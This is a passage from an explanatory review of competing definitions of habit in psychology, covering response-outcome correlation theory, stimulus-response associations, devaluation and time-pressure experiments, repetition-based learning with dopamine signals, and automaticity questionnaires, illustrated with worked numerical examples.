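They assume that the animal divides the recent past into short samples, which last 20 seconds in their simulations, and remembers the last 20 of them. For each sample it registers the number of responses, *b*, and the number of rewards, *o*. It then computes the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two:

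*r* = Σ(*b* − *b̄*)(*o* − *ō*) / √[Σ(*b* − *b̄*)² × Σ(*o* − *ō*)²]

Here *b̄* and *ō* are the averages across the samples in memory. The result is 1 if rewards rise in exact proportion to responses, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

The next table uses invented numbers and only four samples. The ratio schedule rewards one press in five on average, and the interval schedule makes a pellet available about every 20 seconds.

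| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training: presses** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | |
| Pellets on the ratio schedule | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Pellets on the interval schedule | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| **After long training: presses** | 18 | 19 | 18 | 19 | |
| Pellets on the ratio schedule | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

For the first ratio row, the top of the formula is 30 and the bottom is √(125 × 9), or about 33.5, which gives a correlation of 0.89. On the interval schedule, the top is 5 and the bottom is √(125 × 2), or about 15.8, so the correlation is only 0.32. After long training on the ratio schedule, the rat presses so steadily that the correlation falls to 0, even though each press is still as likely to be rewarded as on the first day.

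The animal blends the latest correlation with the average of earlier ones to get its new goal-directed strength:

new *g* = *θ* × *r* + (1 − *θ*) × earlier average

With *θ* at 0.5 and an earlier average of 0.6, the rat on the ratio schedule has a *g* of about 0.75 early in training. If the latest correlation is 0 instead, *g* is 0.3, and it keeps falling as more cycles without a correlation lower the average.

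Habit strength, *h*, follows a different rule. A rewarded press raises it by a fraction of 1 − (*h* + *g*), and an unrewarded press lowers it by a smaller fraction of *h* + *g*. Suppose *h* is 0.2, *g* is 0.3, and the two fractions are 0.1 and 0.01. A rewarded press then adds 0.05 and an unrewarded one subtracts 0.005, so *h* grows even if only one press in five is rewarded. It also grows faster when *g* is low, because each reward is then more surprising. The rule doesn't include the food's identity or current value, so devaluation leaves *h* unchanged.

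### What the reply explains

The theory best explains the results from rats trained on two responses. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained rats to press two levers for two foods, both on interval schedules. These rats stayed sensitive to devaluation, even when only one lever was present at the test. Other rats had a single lever on the same schedule and received the second food free, and they became insensitive. The schedule rewarded pausing in both groups, since a longer wait made the next press more likely to produce food. This reward for pausing is one rival explanation of the difference between schedules, but it can't explain why these two groups differed.

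When a rat has two levers, the correlation between pressing a lever and earning its food can stay high even on an interval schedule. The rat moves back and forth, so in some samples it doesn't press the first lever and gets none of that lever's food. If it presses the first lever 0, 15, 0 and 15 times in four samples and earns 0, 1, 0 and 2 pellets, the correlation is 0.90. More training need not reduce the correlation as long as the rat keeps switching.

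Other two-system theories can also explain Kosaki and Dickinson's two-lever result. In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, the two responses compete, so neither habit grows beyond moderate strength, and simulated animals turn away from the devalued food even after extensive training. The result therefore supports the general framework more than it supports the correlation.

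The theory also explains some of the disagreement about overtraining. On an interval schedule with a fixed wait, rats slow down after each reward and speed up as the next one approaches, so their rate of pressing keeps varying. Perez and Dickinson cite a 2010 study by DeRusso and others in which rats remained sensitive after long training on such a schedule but became insensitive when the wait was random. The theory explains much less about the shock experiment, in which people made one response to each signal, so their rate of responding could not vary.

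Direct tests of the theory have had mixed results. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* (2020) reports that people responded more on ratio schedules than on matched interval schedules. They responded equally on two types of interval schedule that had equivalent correlations but different chances of reward per response, as the theory predicts. But Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, found that rats pressed at similar rates on a ratio schedule and on a special interval schedule that does not favour long pauses. This suggests that rats may respond more slowly on ordinary interval schedules because pauses are rewarded, not because the correlation is low. Both studies measured response rates, which are only indirect evidence about sensitivity to devaluation.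 Garr and others studied this sensitivity directly in 2020 and concluded that goal-directed control on interval schedules did not depend on the correlation.

Garr's overtrained ratio rats are also a problem for the theory, under which *g* should fall on any schedule once pressing becomes steady. A supporter could suggest that these rats kept varying their pace. Experimenters can check this from the record of presses, and the theory is much more informative if they calculate each rat's correlation before devaluing the food.

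Bouton's results are harder to explain with Perez and Dickinson's theory. The theory ties habit strength to the training context, so it correctly implies that moving the rat to a new box should weaken the habit. But it also implies that *g* falls during long training and that the move does not restore it. The rat should therefore press very little in the new box, and any remaining pressing should be goal-directed. If the rat instead presses at a good rate and adjusts fully to the food's value, it must have kept an R-O association that the recent correlation does not measure.

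The theory also needs additions to explain the experiments on cues. S:(R-O) learning would require the animal to compute a separate correlation for each cue, which is a natural extension. The transfer experiments require a different addition. A cue that promotes a response by bringing a food to mind, whatever the food is worth, fits neither *g*, which devaluation switches off, nor *h*, which contains no information about the food.

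## Habit as a response triggered by a cue

Many psychologists define a habit as a response that a cue activates through a learned S-R association. On this definition, outcome insensitivity is at most one of the association's effects. Fastening a seatbelt can therefore be a habit even if the driver still values safety. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) count times of day and a person's own previous action as cues, as well as objects.

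De Houwer quotes two different versions of this definition. Gardner and others include how a habit forms, describing habits as patterns "learned through context dependent repetition". Wood and Neal write of "a rigid contextual cuing of behavior" that does not depend on goals.

To find positive evidence for an S-R association, an experimenter has to show that a cue triggers one particular response. A rat may press more when a light is on only because the light reminds it of food. The cues should therefore predict the same food, and the responses should earn the same food, so that only the pairing of cue with response can explain which response the rat makes. The experimenter must also rule out S:(R-O) learning, in which the cue signals which response will earn food. Watson and colleagues find little direct evidence of this kind. Researchers have mostly inferred the association from responding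 that persists after devaluation.

### From a light to a lever

Watson and colleagues describe an exception, an experiment that Ruth Colwill published in 1994. It had four stages:

1. Rats learned to poke their noses into a hole during one cue and to pull a handle during another. The cues were a light and a tone, and both responses earned the same reward.
2. With no cues present, the rats learned to press a lever for sucrose and pull a chain for polycose, another carbohydrate.
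3. Again without cues, poking now earned one of these new rewards and handle-pulling earned the other.
4. The light and the tone returned, with only the lever and the chain available.

In rats for which the light had accompanied poking, and poking later earned sucrose, the light selectively affected lever pressing, which also earned sucrose, while the tone affected chain pulling. The rats had never pressed the lever or pulled the chain during either cue, and neither cue had ever accompanied sucrose or polycose. Watson and colleagues favour the explanation that the light activated the idea of poking through an S-R association, poking brought sucrose to mind, and sucrose brought the lever to mind.

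Colwill's design rules out the simpler explanation that a cue prompts a response because both have been paired with the same reward. Rescorla (1994), in *Transfer of instrumental control mediated by a devalued outcome*, also found that a cue promotes a new response that has been paired with the same outcome. Colwill's two cues had been paired with the same reward, so the reward could not link the light to the lever in particular.

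A supporter of S:(R-O) learning could still object that if the light calls up the whole relation between poking and its reward, it also calls up poking. Even if the S-R association existed, the later steps in the chain involved sucrose. The experiment is good evidence that a cue can bring a response to mind, but it does not show that the cue can make a rat perform the response regardless of the outcome's value.

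Other experiments also suggest S-R associations. When Rescorla stopped rewarding a response during its cue, rats learned not to make that response during that cue, although their associations with the outcome survived. Rescorla suggested that they had learned an inhibitory S-R association, in which the cue suppresses the response. In *Associations in human instrumental conditioning*, Gámez and Rosas found that people associate both cues and responses with outcomes. Watson and colleagues report that these results also suggested S-R associations.

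### Two cues, two levers and one food

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, tested the same rats for the association and for devaluation. In their first experiment, 20 rats had access to two levers throughout each session. Each cue lasted two minutes and was either white noise with a steady light or rapid clicking with a flashing light. One lever delivered sucrose pellets only during the first cue, and the other delivered the same pellets only during the second. The rats had six sessions on interval schedules. Then, on each of three days, ten rats received lithium chloride after eating pellets, and the other ten received harmless saline.

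In the extinction test, the rats pressed far more on the lever that matched the cue (*F* = 194.32, *p* < .001). *F* compares the variation between conditions with the remaining variation, and a *p* below .05 counts as significant. The averse rats pressed about as much as the others and preferred the matching lever about as strongly (both *p* > .40). When pellets returned, the averse rats pressed less (*F* = 19.31, *p* < .001), which confirmed their aversion.

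Both cues had accompanied the pellets and both levers had earned them, so simple associations with the food could not explain which lever a rat pressed. S:(R-O) learning could, but a rat that relied on it should have pressed less for pellets it now disliked. The half of the test that counts against S:(R-O) learning therefore still depends on a null result, the lack of a detected devaluation effect. With ten rats in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

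The second experiment, with 23 rats, gives some evidence that the insensitivity was not due to a weak aversion or general confusion. For the last three training sessions, one cue still reliably signaled that pressing its lever would be rewarded, while the other did so on only half its appearances. During the reliable cue, devaluation again had no significant effect (*p* > .10). During the unreliable cue, the averse rats pressed that cue's lever less than the controls did (*p* = .010), but not the other lever (*p* = .77). Both results came from the same rats with the same aversion, so neither explanation fits well.

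However, Turner and Balleine analyse devaluation separately for each cue. Finding a significant effect during one cue and a non-significant effect during the other does not establish that the two effects differ. That requires comparing them directly. The rats also preferred the matching lever during the unreliable cue (*F* = 6.53, *p* = .018), even though their responding then depended on the value of the pellets. A cue's control over a particular response is therefore not enough to show that the response is a habit.

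In the first experiment's extinction test, pressing dropped from the first minute of a cue to the second but recovered when the next cue began, and it did not decline further after the first few minutes of the test. This pattern would fit a cue-driven response, but Turner and Balleine point out that they would need goal-directed rats for comparison before treating the persistence as a sign of habit.

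### The old key returns

Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, looked for a particular error rather than a lack of change in behaviour. Their 22 participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four Phoenician letters. They practised one set of letters for 4,000 trials over four days, and learned another set only until they could answer reliably. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the letters in each set.

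With no time limit, long practice did not seem to affect how quickly participants mastered the swapped keys. They needed about 44 trials after four days of practice and about 40 after minimal practice. An experimenter with only this result would have concluded that practice had produced no habit.

The next test controlled how long participants had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth, and the letter appeared 0 to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, they could only guess. With about 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practiced for four days often pressed the old key, and with more time they usually pressed the new one. In the first 300 milliseconds after an accurate answer became possible, the old response was 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

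Hardwick and colleagues propose that a habitual cue triggers only the *preparation* of a response. The old response becomes ready at time *A* and the new one at a later time *B*, when it replaces the old one. Someone who has to act at time *t* therefore makes the old response if only the old one is ready:

P(old response at *t*) = P(*A* < *t*) × [1 − P(*B* < *t*)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* averages 400 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 60, and *B* averages 550 with a standard deviation of 100. If we ignore guesses, someone who acts at 450 milliseconds makes the old response with a probability of 0.80 × 0.84, or about 0.67. At 900 milliseconds the probability is almost zero, although the cue still prepares the old response every time. This makes the difference between habit strength and habit expression precise.

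The formula also makes it harder to infer a habit's strength from errors. If further practice lowers the average of *A* to 350 milliseconds, the probability at 450 milliseconds rises to about 0.80, only because the old response is ready sooner. In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20,000 trials over 20 days and made more old responses under time pressure than the four-day group. Hardwick and colleagues could predict most of that increase from the faster preparation alone. They could not tell from their data whether the cue prepares the old response on every trial or only on some.

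Of the three tests, this one is the best at detecting unwanted responses. It is weaker evidence that participants had stopped representing the result. A hurried person might press the old key because they briefly misremember it as correct, which is how goal-directed accounts explain such slips. Participants also wanted to be correct throughout, so the experiment changed which key worked but not the value of the result. The difference between these two changes may matter, since *Does time pressure reveal habits?* found that giving people more time reduced old responses after the keys changed, but not after devaluation.

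Calling the new response "goal-directed" is also partly an assumption. The response suits the current task, but with enough practice a letter could come to trigger the new key press through an S-R association too.

### Strength from repetition alone

Reward strengthens the link between cue and response in both Thorndike's Law of Effect and the habit rule in Perez and Dickinson's theory, but an S-R definition of habit doesn't require reward to do so. Thorndike also stated a law of exercise, which *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes as the tendency to repeat previous actions regardless of reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig turned that idea into a model of habit in *Habits without values* (2019).

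In their model, habit strength *H* moves towards whatever the animal has just done. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes a rule of this type for situation *s* and action *a* as follows:

chosen action: new *H*(*s*, *a*) = old *H*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [1 − old *H*(*s*, *a*)]

any other action: new *H*(*s*, *a*) = old *H*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [0 − old *H*(*s*, *a*)]

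The learning rate *α* lies between 0 and 1, and every strength starts at 0.5. If *α* is 0.1 and a rat presses a lever instead of pulling a chain three times in a row, the strength of pressing rises to 0.55, 0.595 and then 0.636, while the strength of pulling falls to 0.45, 0.405 and then 0.365. Growth slows as the strength nears 1. After 20 presses in a row, the strength of pressing is 0.939 and the strength of pulling is 0.061.

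The rule does not include reward. The next table lists these strengths beside the cached values from the earlier example, in which the rat falls ill after eating pellets away from the lever.

| Moment | Cached value: press | Cached value: pull | Habit strength: press | Habit strength: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 5 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.061 |
| After the illness, before any press | 5 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.061 |
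| After one press and a bad pellet | 4.3 | 4 | 0.945 | 0.055 |
| After a second press and a bad pellet | 3.67 | 4 | 0.951 | 0.049 |

In both models, the rat is insensitive to the pellet's loss of value until it presses again. After that, each bad pellet lowers the cached value in one model, while each press raises the habit strength in the other. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues object to equating habits with cached values partly because cached values depend on reward.

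A rat that followed habit strength alone would keep pressing for nauseating pellets indefinitely. Adams's overtrained rats pressed less once the pellets returned, so the model needs a goal-directed system that can take over and an arbiter that determines when it does. The arbiter also lets the model account for experiments in which more training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. But because an arbiter can explain either result, the model is hard to test unless the theory specifies in advance when the arbiter will intervene. In 2022, Watson and colleagues saw no direct experimental evidence for the model.

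In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how valuable it was. More frequent choices in training produced stronger habits at test on a frequency-based measure, but this had little relation to value-based measures of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* used modelling to argue that repetition alone builds habits and that their strength depends on the number of repetitions.

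Outside the laboratory, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues fitted sensors to people's toothbrushes for about three weeks (*Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, 2021). They calculated habit strength from the brushing records, using a rule in which habits grow at one rate and decay at another. In two studies, with 40 and 79 participants, the calculated strength predicted later brushing better than people's own reports of their habits. But people who have a lasting reason to brush also brush repeatedly, so the calculated strength would predict later brushing to some extent even if repetition itself had no effect.

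The time-pressure experiment limits how high the learning rate can be. Each letter came up about 1,000 times in four days of practice, and then about 11 times while participants learned the new keys. With *α* at 0.1, those 11 trials would cut the old key's strength from almost 1 to 0.31 and raise the new key's to 0.69, so the old key should not have returned as it did. With *α* at 0.001, the old key's strength would still be about 0.81 and the new key's about 0.19. After minimal practice, the two would be about equal. The model can therefore explain the result only if a habit of this kind builds up over hundreds of repetitions.

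### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

The term in brackets for the chosen action, 1 − *H*, is large when an animal does something it seldom does in that situation. A brain that learned by this rule would need a signal of that size, which researchers call an action prediction error. This error does not depend on the action's result, unlike the reward prediction error that updates a cached value. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* proposed that some dopamine neurons signal the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one.

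Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum and in the ventral striatum, where dopamine tracked reward.

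In the tail, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording and barely responded to reward. The rise shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed and turning did not fully explain the decline. The rise was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger rise again. Rewards that were bigger or smaller than expected made no significant difference.

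Those recordings fit an action prediction error, but they do not show that the signal causes learning. To test this, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side paired with the release. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it. The release therefore does not seem to have worked as a reward.

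A system that only repeats past actions cannot learn the task, because it repeats wrong choices as readily as right ones. In the researchers' simulations, a reward-based system first found the correct choices, and the repetition-based system then strengthened them and gradually took over. The mice showed a similar pattern. Silencing cells in the tail had little effect early in training, but it altered choices more and more once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

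This is good biological evidence for the learning rule in the repetition model. It is less direct evidence about habits as most animal researchers identify them, because the main experiments did not include outcome devaluation. The location also differs from the dorsolateral striatum, which lesion studies of devaluation implicate. When Greenstreet and colleagues recorded from the rear of that region, they found dopamine responses to reward. They suggest that movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum may also be an action prediction error, which other laboratories can test.

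### Reflexes, instructions and remembered episodes

An S-R definition has to exclude some responses that cues trigger. A puff of air makes people blink whatever the blink achieves, but this reflex is not a habit because it is not learned. If a tone regularly comes just before the puff, people learn to blink at the tone. Most researchers would call this learned blink Pavlovian, but the repetition rule, applied literally, would produce a habit, because repeated blinking after the tone would strengthen the link between the tone and the blink. Defenders of the S-R definition can restrict it to instrumental responses, as defenders of outcome insensitivity have to do with theirs, or accept that some conditioned reflexes are habits.

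Instructions are a harder case because someone told to "press left at red" can do so the first time a red light appears. De Houwer cites research suggesting that instructions alone can give a response features of automaticity. If any learned link between a cue and a response counts as a habit, this person has one before pressing anything. Gardner's version avoids this result by requiring repetition. The minimal-practice condition in the time-pressure experiment gives that requirement some support. Participants had learned which key went with each letter well enough to answer reliably, but after the swap they did not go back to pressing the old key when they had to hurry.

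The last case concerns what the link between cue and response consists of. In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed that people store each experience as a separate memory, and that a familiar cue automatically retrieves memories of meeting something similar, along with what they did then. De Houwer explains that retrieval depends on the number and age of these memories. This could explain why participants went back to the old key, because they had pressed it about 1,000 times for each letter and the new one only a few times. Giesen and colleagues' law of recency, on which people retrieve their latest response, would have favoured the new key.

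Episodes and associations can be very hard to tell apart from behaviour. In the repetition model with *α* at 0.1, the strength of pressing after three presses is

0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + (0.729 × 0.5) = 0.636

The first three terms are the contributions of the third, second and first presses, and the last term is what remains of the starting value. A memory that stored all three presses and gave more weight to recent ones would produce the same number. If a habit must involve a single S-R association, two people who behave identically might differ in whether they have a habit, and neither their pressing rates nor their errors under time pressure would necessarily show the difference.

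De Houwer therefore recommends leaving S-R associations out of the definition. Researchers could still define a habit as a learned response that a cue triggers without involving goals, and treat associations and episodes as rival explanations. But an episode can include the result as well as the response. A rat that remembers pressing when the light came on may also remember the pellet, and its pressing is a habit under this broader definition only if the memory of the pellet plays no role. An experimenter would have to devalue the pellets to test this.

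## Habit as automatic behaviour

The rat needs a devaluation test only because this broader definition still requires that a habit not be driven by goals. De Houwer also considers dropping that requirement. A habit would then be behaviour that is automatic, or that results from doing the same thing often in the same setting, or both. This definition would suit researchers who want to know why people start some things so quickly and feel so little control over them, and it is closer to what most people mean by "habit".

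Health and social psychologists already define habit in roughly this way. In *What Makes a Habit?*, Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026) describe habitual behaviours as automatic responses to specific cues, acquired through repetition in stable contexts. In *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) prefer to define habit as the process behind the behaviour, in which "a contextual cue automatically triggers an impulse to act". The impulse comes from an S-R association learned through repetition.

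Gardner and colleagues use "impulse" to mean brain activity that will move the muscles unless something opposes it. Someone with a habit of checking their phone gets an impulse to reach for it at every notification. If they are trying to use it less, that intention also produces an impulse, and the stronger impulse determines what they do. They therefore still have the habit even when they leave the phone in their pocket.

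This definition adds automaticity to the S-R association, and researchers usually measure automaticity by asking people about it. In 2003 Bas Verplanken and Sheina Orbell published a 12-item questionnaire, which Gardner and others later cut to the four items that concern automaticity. People rate how far they agree that they do something "automatically", "without thinking" and "without having to consciously remember", and that they start doing it before they realize they are doing it.

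Orbell and Verplanken object to including impulses in the definition of habit because the word can lead people to confuse habit with impulsive behaviour, and because they think the association can explain the behaviour without an impulse. Gardner and colleagues keep impulses in the definition because some ways of breaking a habit weaken the association, while others only stop the impulse from becoming behaviour.

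### What "automatic" means

In *The four horsemen of automaticity*, Bargh (1994) lists awareness, intention, efficiency and control as separate features, and holds that complex social behaviour usually combines them in varying ways. In *Automaticity*, Moors (2016) adds speed and defines each feature without mentioning the others. The last column of the table applies these definitions to typing, one of Moors's examples of a typical automatic skill.

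| Feature | What it means | A skilled typist's keystrokes |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended | No goal of doing it causes it | No, because the typist wants to write the word |
| Hard to stop | A goal of preventing or interrupting it fails | Mostly no, since the typist can stop when the phone rings |
| Unconscious | The person is unaware of what sets it off, of what it produces, or of the step from one to the other | Partly, since the typist sees the text but does not notice choosing each key |
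| Efficient | It needs little attention | Yes |
| Fast | It takes little time | Yes |

Some psychologists have assumed that these features always occur together, for instance because they believed that people must be conscious of a process to control it. Moors and De Houwer argued in 2006 that this assumption had little support. Typing, for example, is efficient but intended, so efficiency does not guarantee that a process is unintended. Moors's later review of the evidence also counts against a perfect fit between goals, attention and consciousness.

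Moors adds that the features describe the conditions under which a process can occur, not fixed properties of the process, and that one condition can make up for another. A person with very little time to process a picture may still manage it if they pay more attention or the picture is brighter. Someone might therefore make coffee without attention in their own kitchen but need a good deal of it in a friend's.

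A researcher who calls a behaviour automatic should therefore specify which features of automaticity it has. An average over the four questionnaire items does not show this, because a person who answers 7, 7, 1 and 1 on a seven-point scale gets the same score as a person who answers 4 to every item. People tend to give similar answers to all four items, but that may only mean that they do not distinguish between the features when they describe themselves.

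A definition that calls habits unconscious should also specify what the person is unaware of. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* reports an experiment in which 75 people practised responses to pictures and then saw the pictures either clearly or behind a mask that kept them out of awareness. With visible pictures, people did better when the practised response was still correct. The researchers concluded that a habit needs a consciously perceived cue. But masking also weakens the cue, so people may not have taken in enough of each picture to tell it from the others. Either way, a definition of habit should not require people to be unaware of the cue. They could still be unaware of how the cue leads to the response, which is closer to what the questionnaire covers.

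### Going to the gym

Suppose Tom leaves work at six every Tuesday and is halfway to the gym before he thinks about it. Once there, he chooses his exercises carefully and watches his posture. Every week, Maria has to talk herself into going, but from the changing room onwards she follows the same routine each time while listening to a podcast. Tom goes to the gym automatically but exercises deliberately, and Maria does the reverse.

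Gardner and colleagues call these habitual instigation and habitual execution. They count a behaviour as habitual if either part is automatic, so both Tom and Maria qualify. Most theorists require both parts to be automatic, which would exclude them. Gardner and colleagues think that the same kind of association underlies both parts, and that the distinction is mainly useful for changing behaviour. Instigation affects how often people exercise, and execution affects what they do once they are there. The distinction also provides a reply to critics who doubt that anything as complex as exercise could become a habit, because a complicated activity can still have a simple automatic start.

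People can also trigger a habit deliberately. Gardner and colleagues mention that someone with a habit of exercising in the gym may go there despite feeling unenthusiastic, because being there will set the habit off.

In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked people about their behaviour as they went about their day, and distinguished starting a behaviour from carrying it out. About two-thirds of what people did began from habit, according to AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study*, and they carried out nearly nine in ten behaviours without much conscious thought, according to Workplace Insight's *Most daily behaviours are driven by habits, rather than conscious decisions*. Their exercise, like Tom's, often began from habit, but they were less likely to do it on autopilot than other behaviours.

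These figures depend heavily on the definition of habit. Most of the habits also matched people's intentions, so the study doesn't show how many would have continued if people had stopped valuing the outcomes.

If a doctor told Tom and Maria that exercise would harm them for the next month, Tom might well set off for the gym on Tuesday anyway, but Maria would stay at home and never start her routine. This devaluation test would therefore classify Tom's exercise as a habit and Maria's as goal-directed, even though her hour in the gym is much more automatic than his.

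Testing a single step might give a different result. If the doctor had ruled out only the rowing machine, Maria might sit down at it without thinking, because each step of her routine has a beginning of its own. What counts as starting therefore depends on how finely we divide the behaviour. (Whether a routine like hers runs as a single unit is the question behind the action-chunk definition.)

### Automatic behaviour with a purpose

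Maria's routine is automatic, but she does it to stay fit. The main objection to defining habit by automaticity is that automatic behaviour can serve a goal in this way. De Houwer reports that psychologists now generally accept that automatic behaviour need not be driven by a stimulus alone. One of Bargh's categories, goal-dependent automaticity, covers processes that run by themselves only while the person has a certain goal.

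Automatic behaviour can still be goal-directed. A typist doesn't choose the three keys in "the" one by one, but the fingers move only because the typist wants to write that word, and they stop if the client cancels the document. Similarly, a practised driver can steer round a bend in the middle of a conversation while still adjusting from moment to moment to where the car is heading. If automaticity is enough for habit, typing and steering count as habits, along with flicking a light switch that has been broken for a week.

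Goals can also become active automatically. Bargh proposed in 1990 that if people often pursue a goal in a certain situation, the situation can come to activate the goal without their noticing. Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis, whose experiment on travel goals came up earlier, treated habits as links between a goal and a way of reaching it. For a student who always cycles, wanting to get to a lecture brings the bicycle to mind at once. On this account, the response can be fast, effortless and unplanned, but it should not occur when the student doesn't want to go anywhere. De Houwer notes that some researchers now use goals to explain even addictive behaviour, which is often the standard example of automatic behaviour.

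Defenders of the definition can answer that habit includes only automatic behaviour that does not depend on goals. Wood and Neal's definition, quoted earlier, already excludes dependence on goals, and Wood and colleagues add that people can perform a habitual response while also pursuing a goal. On this view, fastening a seatbelt could be a habit, but the typist's keystrokes would not be.

This reply brings outcome insensitivity back, though it now applies more to the impulse than to the behaviour. A questionnaire cannot distinguish the two kinds of automaticity, because typists and people who reach for a seatbelt in a parked car would both agree that they act without thinking. In the earlier equation, *a* stood for a route from cue to response that bypasses the value of the result, and *v* for the route that depends on that value. Practice could make either route fast and effortless. A researcher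 needs something like a devaluation test to find out which route is producing the response.

Someone could reject the reply and accept that skilled typing is a habit, which would do no harm for many purposes. But health psychologists want people to form good habits largely because they expect habits to last when motivation fades, and there is reason to expect this only of goal-independent habits. If people floss because of an automatically activated wish for healthy gums, they should stop flossing when they lose that wish.

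The evidence that everyday habits can outlast a change of mind is too weak to support this hope. Many studies find that intentions predict behaviour less well in people with strong habits. Gardner and colleagues object that these studies usually compare a strong habit with a weak intention to do the same thing, such as a spending habit in somebody who only slightly intends to spend. A firm intention to save would be a harder test. Laboratory studies suggest that habitual behaviour can persist against an opposing intention, but observational studies often fail to find this. Gardner and colleagues can accept both results, since an intention may override a habitual impulse that is still present, but then persistent behaviour cannot define habit.

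### Ratings and slips in the same people

If automaticity and outcome insensitivity are signs of the same thing, practice should increase both. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports two experiments that measured both in the same people. Participants played a skateboarder collecting ice creams from passing vans and scooters. Each vehicle carried one of four ice creams, and participants had 600 milliseconds to press the spacebar before seeing which one. Two of the ice creams added a point and the other two subtracted one.

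During training, one pair of ice creams was always valuable when vans appeared and the other pair when scooters appeared, so the correct response to each vehicle, pressing or holding back, never changed. After training, players rated how automatic each response had been. In the test, vans and scooters appeared together, and the experimenters announced at the start of each block which two ice creams were now valuable. Half of the vehicles then required the opposite of the practised response. Players could no longer see the ice creams or their scores.

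The table gives the main results, with partial eta squared as the effect size. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation that a factor explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. "Slips" are the extra presses for ice creams that had lost their value, compared with ice creams that had always been worthless.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
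|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 39 |
| Appearances of each vehicle in training, short and long | 32 and 96 | 74 and 518 |
| Effect of a changed value on accuracy | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Did longer training enlarge that effect? | Not detectably (*p* = .967) | Not detectably (*p* = .954) |
| Automaticity ratings out of 7, short and long | 4.35 and 4.50 (pressing only) | 4.8 and 5.3 (all responses) |
| Correlation between ratings and slips, short training | −0.01 | −0.13 |
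| Correlation between ratings and slips, long training | −0.00 | 0.48 |

Players did worse when a value had changed. Longer training did not increase this effect, but it did raise automaticity ratings, slightly in the first experiment (*p* = .04, for pressing only) and clearly in the second (*p* < .001, effect size 0.30). In the second experiment, players who rated their long-practised presses as more automatic made more slips with them (*p* = .002).

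Practice raised the ratings, and people who gave higher ratings made more slips, yet practice did not increase slips. These findings are compatible because the correlation compares different people, while the effect of practice compares two sets of responses in the same people. Three invented players illustrate this.

| Player | Rating, short training | Rating, long training | Slips, short training | Slips, long training |
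|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12% | 5% |
| B | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6% | 10% |
| C | 5.5 | 6.0 | 12% | 15% |

Practice raises every rating by half a point, and the average slip rate is 10 per cent after either short or long training. After long training, however, players with higher ratings make more slips than those with lower ratings.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect of practice on slips. Ratings rose by half a point, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation. If automaticity caused slips in line with the correlation of 0.48, we would expect slips to rise by only about 0.2 of a standard deviation. An experiment with 39 people would detect a rise that small less than a quarter of the time, assuming that a person's slips after short and long training correlate at about 0.5. The result is therefore poor evidence that practice has no effect on slips, though it doesn't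 show an effect either.

The correlation is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.69, and the interval in the first experiment runs from about −0.38 to 0.37, so a true correlation of 0.3 would fit both. The correlation is unlikely to have arisen because careless people also give high ratings, since the same people showed no such correlation for briefly practised responses, and the two correlations differed significantly (*p* = .002).

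The researchers also raise the possibility that a response feels automatic because the person recalls the ice cream so fluently. Fluent recall alone should help people notice that the ice cream has lost its value. But as in the transfer experiments with rats, a cue might bring an outcome to mind, and the thought of that outcome might trigger a response, without the person considering the outcome's current value. People with fluent recall could then report high automaticity and make slips without any direct S-R association.

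Slips also depend on how well people can override a response, as they did for Anna and Ben. In the first experiment, people with higher working memory scores lost less accuracy when values changed (a correlation of −0.51). The researchers excluded anyone who pressed on fewer than a quarter of the trials where an ice cream had become valuable, which removed eight people from the first experiment and six from the second. Some of them may have misunderstood the task, but a strong habit of holding back would produce the same failure.

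### Can anyone detect the impulse?

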